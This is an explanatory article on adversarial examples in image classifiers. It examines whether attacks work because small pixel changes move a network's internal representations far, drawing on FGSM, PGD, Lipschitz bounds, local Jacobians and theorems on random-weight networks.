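# Do adversarial examples arise because small input changes move a network's internal representations far?

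## Adversarial examples and the claim about internal change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers tuned on examples) correctly labels a picture of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network labels the picture as something else, often with high confidence. Researchers first described the effect in 2013, and most defences against it have failed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the problem unsolved after more than a decade of work. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that researchers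 have not agreed on the mechanism.

A network processes an image in stages, each of which represents the image as a list of numbers. One possible explanation for adversarial examples is that a tiny change in the pixels grows from stage to stage until the numbers near the end are far from what they would have been, and this causes the wrong label. Applied papers sometimes state something close to this as background. For example, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scanning, describes attacks as shifting data points through feature space from the true class's region into another's. But a point can move into another class's region without moving far, and the explanation combines several claims that need separate evidence.

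### From pixels to a label

A network receives a digital image as a list of numbers. The widely used CIFAR-10 collection contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each picture 32 pixels on a side. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture becomes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A picture from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, typically becomes 150,528 numbers. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection becomes 784, one brightness value per pixel.

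The basic unit of computation in a neural network is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write as σ(w·x + b). A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function σ, called the activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

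A layer's *representation* of an image is the list of activation values the layer produces for that image. A list of 500 values is a point in a 500-dimensional space, so two representations can be near each other or far apart. The *displacement* at a layer is the distance between that layer's representations of the original and the altered image.

The last layer produces one number per class, called the class scores, or logits. The softmax function converts them into positive values that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so the label is the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. However an attack works internally, it succeeds only if another class's score exceeds the correct class's score.

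Training sets a network's weights using a loss function, which measures how bad the network's answer is for an image whose label is known. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction of change in each weight that would reduce the loss. Most attacks are based on the gradient with respect to the image instead. With the weights held fixed, this gradient gives the direction of change in each pixel that would make the answer worse.

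### What counts as a small change

Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered input lies within a set distance of the original, a person would put both in the same class, and the network classifies the original correctly but the altered version wrongly. The condition about human judgement is needed because a large enough change can turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, and the new label is then correct. In practice, researchers rarely ask people about each image. Instead, they set a limit on the size of the change, written ε, that is small enough for them to assume a person would put both images in the same class.

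Researchers usually measure the size of an input change in one of two ways. The first is the largest change to any pixel value (L∞), which lets an attacker alter every value in the image by up to ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this measure by noting that ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a change smaller than one step, which is below the precision of the data. The second is Euclidean length (L2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels or slight changes to many. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

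For CIFAR-10, the most common limit on the change to any pixel value is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If all 3,072 values in an image change by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.7. By comparison, two images of pure random noise are roughly 23 apart. Work on ImageNet often uses a tighter limit, such as the 4/255 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly.

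A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within the limit. Nobody can try every such change, so published figures are the share of images that withstood the attacks tried, and a better attack can only lower them. Salvatore and colleagues include an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255.

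### The standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method or **FGSM**. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a single step with ε at 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. FGSM is fast and fairly crude. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats resistance to it as the minimum for calling a network robust in any meaningful sense.

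**PGD** (projected gradient descent) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size. After each step, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted range, then recomputes the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. They also trained networks on PGD-altered images with the correct labels, a procedure called *adversarial training*.

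The **Carlini-Wagner attack** looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network output the wrong label the attacker has chosen. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the network outputs that label. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded against it on every image.

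Such episodes led to **AutoAttack**, a fixed suite of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. The suite combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD, FAB, which searches for a minimal change, and Square Attack, which only queries the network and uses no gradients. An image counts as safe if all four attacks fail.

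The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant leaves every label the same, but the computed gradient can round to zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Smaller differences persist among current networks. One ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* keeps 56.1% accuracy under PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

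### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, before any of these attacks existed. They used a general-purpose optimisation method to search for the smallest Euclidean change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried on every network they studied. Their most famous pictures came from AlexNet, whose 2012 contest win had transformed computer vision. AlexNet labelled altered images of a school bus and a dog "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps.

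The result on handwritten digits was more telling. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Targeted distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a small network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is about sixteen times larger and equal to the full range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the small two-hidden-layer networks, even though it was larger than the targeted distortions for those networks.

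So the size of the input change cannot explain the error, and its direction must matter a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues thought the harmful directions might be those along which the network magnifies a change. They wrote that small changes to the input produce large changes at the output of the last layer, and they calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. They suggested penalizing the bounds during training.

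The paper also reported that many of the altered images caused errors in other networks. A large literature followed. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The remarks from 2013 contain three claims, about size, cause and remedy. Each can be true or false on its own, though people often accept or reject them together.

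The **size claim** is that attacks displace representations unusually far. Any change to an image moves its representations somewhat, so "unusually" must be judged against a *harmless reference*, the displacement caused by changes that should not matter, such as random noise. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) make a modern version of this claim in *A Few Large Shifts*. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, they measured the *gain* between consecutive layers, which is the displacement after a layer divided by the displacement before it. At least one gain exceeded the limit they had set from harmless transformations in 87.5% of attacked images, against 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. This is strong evidence of a tendency, but about one attacked image in eight showed no abnormal gain anywhere. The claim would fail if successful attacks generally moved representations no further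 than equally large harmless changes to the input do.

The **cause claim** is that the large displacement produces the wrong label. This could be false even if the size claim is true, because the displacement might only accompany the error. For instance, most of it might lie in directions that don't affect the class scores. Evidence against the cause claim could come from moving representations just as far by other means and finding that the label stays the same, or from finding labels that change when the representation has hardly moved.

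*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that adversarial errors can occur without runaway growth of the change inside the network. The proof covers networks with random weights in which, with high probability, no layer can stretch a change by more than a fixed factor. In these networks, a single gradient step flips the label in at least 95% of cases. For typical inputs, the step is tiny compared with the input and close to the shortest that could work. The proof does not settle what happens in a working classifier, because these networks are untrained, have a fixed number of layers and use smooth activation functions.

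The **remedy claim** is that limiting the displacement removes the vulnerability. A network with small displacements that still failed under attack would be evidence against it, provided that the attack was *adaptive*, meaning that its designer knew the defence fully and targeted it. But displacement has to shrink relative to the margin to reduce the vulnerability. Dividing all the class scores by ten divides both their displacement and the margin by ten, so every label stays the same, including the wrong ones. If displacement shrinks so far that no permitted input change can close the margin, then no such change can alter the label. Whether training can achieve this while keeping the network accurate is an open question.

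### The main rivals

Three other explanations compete with the hypothesis or overlap with it.

- **The decision boundary is simply close.** Salvatore and colleagues argue that the images a standard network confidently assigns to any one class spread through nearly all the available dimensions (about 3,060 of 3,072 on CIFAR-10), so that every image lies a short step from every class.
- **The change carries features that really predict the class.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, hold that image collections contain patterns that are useful for classification but brittle and meaningless to people, and that attacks exploit them, a view that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes.
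- **Overlapping features interfere.** Gorton and Lewis point to *superposition*, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, which lets an attacker add up many slight overlaps into one large false signal.

The close-boundary account challenges the claim most directly, because a small change can push an input across a nearby decision boundary without moving its internal representation unusually far. The other two accounts are compatible with a large displacement but differ on what it consists of.

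## How a small input change can grow inside a network

In a ReLU network, a change can grow only through the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, which can stretch or shrink the distance between two representations. ReLU then leaves that distance the same or shrinks it. Szegedy and colleagues used this in 2013 to calculate an upper limit on the growth in AlexNet. The limit is far above the growth that occurs in practice, and later work found that an attack can succeed with very little growth.

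### The product bound

Suppose a layer turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the layer's weight matrix and b is its bias vector. If an attacker adds a change r to the input, the values before ReLU go from Wx + b to Wx + Wr + b. The difference, Wr, doesn't depend on x or b. ReLU cannot increase this difference, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. So the layer's output moves by at most the length of Wr.

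That length depends on the direction of r. The changes of length 1 form a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid. The *singular values* of W are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, so the largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any change. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is its largest gain over all pairs of inputs. A ReLU layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

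In a chain of layers, each layer may stretch what the previous layers have already stretched, so the limits multiply:

Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ to s_K are the largest singular values of the K layers' weight matrices. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives this bound for any activation function that, like ReLU, never increases the distance between two inputs. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. This is also a matrix multiplication, and Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to find the matrix's largest singular value. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

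| AlexNet layer | Upper bound on the layer's gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,440 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,900 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,500 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | about 790,000 |

A small enough product would guarantee that small input changes can't alter the label. If the list of class scores can move by at most L times the length of the input change, the gap between two scores can move by at most √2 × L times that length. So no change shorter than the margin divided by (√2 × L) can alter the label. With L at 790,000 and a margin of 10, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 0.000009. Changing one colour value by one brightness step has a length of 0.004, over 400 times longer, so the guarantee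 has no practical use for AlexNet. Some researchers get useful guarantees by building networks with small Lipschitz constants from the start.

A large product, as Szegedy and colleagues warned, does not show that a network is vulnerable.

### Why the bound is too high

The product bound equals the true gain only when the change that each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Consider two layers that each handle two numbers, with every unit switched on. The first layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the two layers together multiply each number by 1, so the true gain is 1 in every direction.

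This example also matters for the claim that large internal movements cause adversarial examples. Someone who measured only the middle of this network could find that the representation there moved ten times as far as the input, even though the output moved no further than the input did.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap in practice. For the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, the product bound was 2,510. For a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the paper then divided the distance between each pair's representations after the last convolutional layer by the distance between their pixels. The largest ratio was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the product bound was almost ten trillion and the largest ratio was 0.048.

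The paper gives two reasons for the gap. First, a layer may stretch inputs most in a direction that the previous layer never produces, as in the two-layer example. Second, ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, tend to bring representations closer together. Removing ReLU raised the largest ratio from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet.

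Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known exact method stays fast enough to be practical for large networks. They obtained better upper bounds by analysing consecutive layers in pairs, which partly accounts for how well the layers' directions match.

### The gain around a single image

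An attacker starts from a particular image, so the gain near that image matters more than the largest gain anywhere. For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on, if its total is positive, or off. The record of which units are on is the network's *activation pattern*. As long as the pattern stays the same, ReLU only multiplies each total by 1 or 0, and the effect of the whole network on a small change is a single matrix:

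J = W_K × D_(K−1) × W_(K−1) × … × D₁ × W₁

Each D is a matrix that keeps the units that are on and removes the others. J is the *local Jacobian*. If a change r is too small to switch any unit on or off, the output moves by exactly Jr. The largest singular value of J is therefore the largest possible gain close to that image. This value avoids both faults of the product bound because it is computed after the matrices are multiplied together and the inactive units are removed.

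*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* calculated this value for AlexNet's convolutional layers at 500 ImageNet images. The largest was 1.44, compared with the product bound of 2,510. Images of random noise gave much lower values than photographs of a tench, a fish, so sensitivity depends on the image as well as the weights.

A gain of 1.44 is modest, but it is about 200 times the largest ratio between pairs of photographs. So, per unit of pixel distance, a tiny change in the worst direction can move the representation far more than swapping one photograph for another. This supports the size claim, though the comparison is not quite fair, because photographs are far apart and the local Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. The paper concludes that the high gain holds only in a small neighbourhood and that the worst direction varies considerably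 from image to image.

Larger changes switch units on and off, so J no longer describes their effect exactly. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) gives upper bounds on how much networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can amplify input changes up to a chosen size. These bounds were well below the product bound when the chosen size was small, and they rose as it increased.

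The effect of random noise depends on the other singular values of J too. For a random direction, the average squared gain is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and J has one singular value of 10, with all the others at 0.1. The worst-case gain is 10, but the typical gain for random noise is about 0.2. An attack can then move the representation about fifty times as far as equally large noise does, even though the network shrinks almost every change.

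To alter the label, however, a change has to close the margin. The margin has its own gradient with respect to the image, and for small changes, the shortest change that closes the margin has a length of about

margin ÷ length of the margin's gradient

A network can therefore be vulnerable because its gradient is large or because its margin is small.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples do not require a change to grow unusually from layer to layer. They considered the weighted sum inside a single neuron or a linear classifier. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε increases the sum most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one. These changes all add to the sum, so with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, it grows by ε × m × n.

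Suppose a neuron reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, its weights are all 0.01 in size, with mixed signs, and each value can change by at most 8/255. The aligned change moves the neuron's total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The two changes are equally large by either of the usual measures, but the aligned one typically has about 55 times the effect.

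A shift of 0.96 is large compared with the effect of ordinary input differences on this neuron. Replacing one image of random noise with another typically moves the total by only 0.23, even though that change has length 23, about thirteen times the length of the attack.

Whether the change has grown depends on how one measures it. The total moved by 0.96, which is 31 times the largest change to any single input, 0.031. But the Euclidean length of the input change was 1.74, so by that measure the change shrank, with a gain of 0.55. The product bound uses Euclidean length, so by that bound this neuron doesn't magnify any change. The attack stands out because changes in other directions barely affect the neuron's total.

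By the same argument, larger images should be easier to attack. If ε and the size of the weights stay fixed, the aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. Weights are often smaller in layers with more inputs, which slows the growth of both shifts, but the ratio of the aligned shift to the random shift is still the square root of the number of inputs.

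*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of image size on a range of modern networks by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of inputs but kept the content the same. The distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell steadily as resolution rose, including for networks designed to be more robust. This agrees with the linear explanation, but other explanations based on high-dimensional geometry predict the same trend. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

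### Random and worst-case directions

The factor of 55 in the example is the square root of 3,072, the number of inputs, and the same relationship holds for linear classifiers in general. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that a linear classifier with d inputs withstands random noise about √d times as long as the shortest successful attack. A linear classifier that separates two classes has a flat boundary, and the shortest route to it runs along the classifier's weight vector. A step in a random direction typically covers only about 1/√d of its length along that route, so random noise must be about √d times as long to reach the boundary.

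The exact factor depends on how often the noise may change the label. The authors calculated that if this limit is 1%, a classifier with 2,500 inputs withstands noise at least 15 times as long as the attack, a lower bound smaller than √2,500, which is 50. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. The average attack needed a length of 0.08, while the classifier withstood random noise of length 0.97.

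In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the rule to any classifier whose boundaries are nearly flat. They also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions and combinations of them. The shortest successful attack should then be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack. They tested this on trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the boundaries of ordinary trained networks are close to flat near real images.

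For ImageNet, √d is about 400, so random noise has to be hundreds of times as long as an attack to alter the label. But an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted attack, which may still be hard to see. Harmful changes are therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, but an attacker with even a little control over the direction can find them easily.

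Training on random noise is also a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, then attacked them with FGSM at a limit of 0.25. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Given these results, comparing the effects of adversarial changes and random noise on class scores is a weak test of the size claim. Any linear classifier in high dimensions responds far more to a change aligned with its weights than to equally large noise, so the same difference in a deep network does not show that anything unusual is happening inside it. Comparing the effects on a hidden layer is more informative, because the layer's representation has many dimensions in which noise can displace it.

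### Near-linear or strongly nonlinear?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues instead described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling almost never finds. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

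Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. In one experiment, they moved a handwritten 4 step by step along the FGSM direction and recorded all ten class scores. Each score traced a few nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. In a small pocket, they would have disappeared after a short distance. Near-linearity also explains why FGSM works, since its single step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose units such as ReLU partly because near-linear networks are easier to train.

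"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses the linear view to explain why different models often make the same mistake. When both a deep network and a simple linear classifier mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a model whose units respond only near a stored example, the figure was 54.3%. So the models seem to share a linear component, but it does not account for all their errors.

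The evidence favours the view that adversarial examples arise because networks are nearly linear over the view that they lie in isolated pockets of input space. But networks are not exactly linear. PGD, which recalculates the gradient after every step, usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM, which calculates it once, so the gradient must change along the way.

Near-linearity does not explain why the margin is small enough for an attacker to cross. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proposed that it is small because the classifier is not flexible enough for its task. In their example, a classifier must tell pictures of a vertical line from those of a horizontal one, and the vertical pictures are also slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can label every picture correctly by adding up the brightness. With four pixels and a small enough difference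 in brightness, a change of length 0.1 alters its label. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the orientation, and altering its label takes a change of length 0.71, which visibly turns the line.

The linear classifier in this example has a gain of exactly 1, so it does not amplify input changes. A small change can still fool it because it relies on a tiny difference between the classes, which makes its margin tiny. However, a four-pixel picture is much simpler than a photograph.

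### What happens in networks with random weights

If training caused the vulnerability, an untrained network should not have it. Several groups have tested this mathematically by studying networks with random weights, as they are just before training begins. These networks usually have one output, whose sign serves as the label. They are useless as classifiers, but the test is only whether a tiny change to the input can flip the sign.

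Daniely and Mehalel give the clearest version of the argument in their 2026 paper on convolutional networks. With high probability, the output for a given input is at most a in absolute value, and its gradient has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient also changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill over that distance therefore lowers a positive output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Moving uphill flips a negative output in the same way.

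Neither a nor C depends on the network's number of inputs, but the length of a typical input grows with the square root of that number. The necessary change is therefore a smaller fraction of the input's length when the network has more inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the fraction is about 1.8% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% for one the size of an ImageNet picture.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) had already proved a similar theorem for fully connected ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, provided the widest layer is not extremely wide compared with the narrowest. With high probability, a step along the gradient flips the output's sign and leaves the output at least as far from zero as before. ReLU makes the proof harder because the gradient can jump whenever a unit switches on or off.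 The paper shows that the combined effect of these switches is small in wide networks, so the network behaves almost like a linear function near the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and covered many other activation functions. Its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack.

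None of these attacks depends on the change growing out of control as it passes through the layers. Bartlett and colleagues had to prove that a small region around the input stays reasonably small from layer to layer, because if it spread too far, too many units would switch on or off and the network would no longer be nearly linear there. Daniely and Mehalel's proof also needed an upper limit on how much each layer can stretch a change. The attacks work for the same reason as the one on the single neuron. With random weights, the weighted terms of an ordinary input mostly cancel, so the output is small, and the attack uses a change whose terms don't cancel.

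The ReLU theorem fails for extremely deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers is at least the cube of the number of inputs, and the layers are wide enough, the output is nearly the same for all inputs of a given length, so an attacker has no other label to reach. This is because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two representations. Two inputs at right angles are typically about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 degrees apart after two. For CIFAR-10, their result would require about 29 billion layers, so it doesn't apply to real networks, but it does show that adding layers need not make a change grow.

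Convolutional networks took longer to analyse. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used an argument based on rotations rather than gradients. A convolutional network receives a list of values, called channels, at each position in the image, and Daniely considered all the inputs produced by applying the same rotation to every list. Random weights have no preferred direction, so the original input can be treated as a random choice from these rotated inputs. If the activation function satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x), reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so each label covers half of the rotated inputs. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that contains half of all rotations, so the original input is very likely to have a near neighbour with the other label.

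For these activation functions, the proof holds whatever the number, width or weights of the layers after the first. It therefore applies however much those layers magnify a change, which makes it one of the strongest theoretical arguments against treating growth as a necessary cause. A second theorem in the paper covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. But the guaranteed distance is small only if each position has many channels, and a colour photograph has three. The proof also doesn't show how to find the attack.

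Daniely and Mehalel's single gradient step does provide a method, but their proof assumes that the number of channels does not increase too much from one layer to the next. Real image networks often widen sharply at the start. AlexNet's first layer, for instance, increases the number of channels from 3 to 96.

### What remains open about trained networks

The theorems do not show that trained networks fail for the same reason as random ones. The proofs require weights that are independent of the input. Training increases the margins on the training images, which should make attacks harder, but it also changes the gradients. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Trained networks have nearly flat boundaries and nearly straight score curves, which suggests that they often remain nearly linear, at least near real images.

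Proofs about trained networks cover only simple cases. Montanari and Wu describe a 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues about two-layer ReLU networks trained to perfect accuracy on their training examples. It proves that these networks are vulnerable if the number of training examples is at most about the square root of the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, that limit would be about 55 pictures, but the training set has 50,000.

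## How internal change is measured

A network's weights alone do not show how far an attack moves its representations. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, reasoned that a network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can amplify an input change, is usually close to the product of its layers' constants, so a tiny input change should become a large one by the last layers. But for AlexNet's convolutional layers, the product of the constants is over 1,700 times the largest gain found around any of 500 photographs. Researchers therefore run the original and the altered image through the network and compare the resulting representations. Whether a change counts as large often depends on how they make the comparison.

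In the formulas below, h is a layer's representation of the original image and h′ is the same layer's representation of the altered one.

### Distances between two representations

The displacement is the Euclidean distance ‖h′ − h‖. It tends to be larger in layers with more values. If every value changes by 0.1, the displacement is 2.3 in a layer with 512 values and 25.6 in a layer with 65,536. Dividing by √D, where D is the number of values, gives 0.1 in both cases. Yun and colleagues use the square of this quantity:

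d = ‖h′ − h‖² ÷ D

Averaging over all the values can hide a large change in a few of them. If one value out of 10,000 changes by 5 and the others stay the same, the root-mean-square change is only 0.05, but that one value might determine the label.

Another option is to divide by the length of the original representation:

relative displacement = ‖h′ − h‖ ÷ ‖h‖

Dividing displacement by the representation's length allows for layers that work on different scales, but it misleads when all representations in a layer have a large part in common. Suppose every representation has a length of about 100, and those of unrelated images are about 5 apart. An attack that moves a representation by 5 has a relative displacement of only 5%, yet replacing the image with an unrelated one would move it about as far. In such a layer, it is better to compare the displacement with the typical distance between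 representations of unrelated images.

*Cosine distance* compares directions and ignores lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − (h · h′) ÷ (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

Cosine distance is 0 for representations that point the same way and 1 for representations at right angles. An attack that halved every value in a representation would produce a cosine distance of 0, even though it could halve the gaps between the class scores. The same cosine distance can also mean different things at different depths. ReLU layers with random weights bring representations closer in angle, so a cosine distance of 0.3 would be more remarkable in a late layer of such a network than in an early one.

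All these distances treat every direction in a layer alike, but the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A long displacement in one direction may not affect them, while a short one in another may affect them strongly. So none of these distances can show by itself that a displacement caused an error.

### Gain between layers and the Jacobian

Yun and colleagues calculate the gain between two consecutive layers as

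A = d after ÷ (d before + 0.0001)

The small constant keeps the ratio finite when the earlier displacement is close to zero. Because d is a squared distance, a layer that triples the length of a change has a gain of about 9 if the number of values stays the same. If the number of values falls, the division by D raises the gain. For example, a layer that turns 4,096 values into 64 and leaves the length of a change the same has a gain of about 64. The gains of harmless changes rise by the same factor, so Yun and colleagues compare each gain only with the gains of harmless changes between the same two layers.

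The gain of an attack describes the effect of a change in only one direction. The local Jacobian J describes the effect of every sufficiently small change, and its largest singular value is the worst-case gain. Researchers usually estimate this value by power iteration, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes for the weight matrix of a single layer. The method starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The direction turns towards the one that the matrix stretches most. Each step multiplies the remaining error in the direction by roughly the square of the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If that ratio is 0.9, fifty steps cut the error about 38,000-fold.

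The *Frobenius norm* of J is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. Its square also equals the sum of J's squared singular values, so the norm describes the average effect of random noise.

How much the two norms can differ depends on the number of outputs. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value and never larger than √r times it, where r is the number of nonzero singular values. Ten class probabilities sum to 1, so r is at most 9 and the norms differ by at most a factor of three. In a hidden layer with 512 units, they can differ by a factor of about 23. A low Frobenius norm for ten class probabilities therefore rules out a high worst-case gain for tiny changes. In a hidden layer, one direction can have a gain far above the average even when the Frobenius norm is modest.

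Measuring changes in class probabilities can make a network look less sensitive than it is, a problem that the Jacobian of the class scores avoids. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is exactly ½, not 1, as an earlier paper reported, so softmax at least halves every change in the class scores. When the network is confident, softmax removes nearly all of the change. With two classes and a winning probability of 0.9999, the probability changes by only about 0.0001 per unit change in the gap between the scores.

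### Estimating the steepest slope nearby

If an attack goes beyond the small area that the Jacobian describes, the relevant quantity is the *local Lipschitz constant*, the largest gain within a set distance of the image. Luo and colleagues review several ways to bound or calculate it. Fast-Lip, for example, works out which ReLU units stay on everywhere within that distance, which stay off, and which might switch. It gets a guaranteed upper bound by assuming the worst case for those that might switch. LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact value for some measures of distance, but exact calculation takes too long for large networks.

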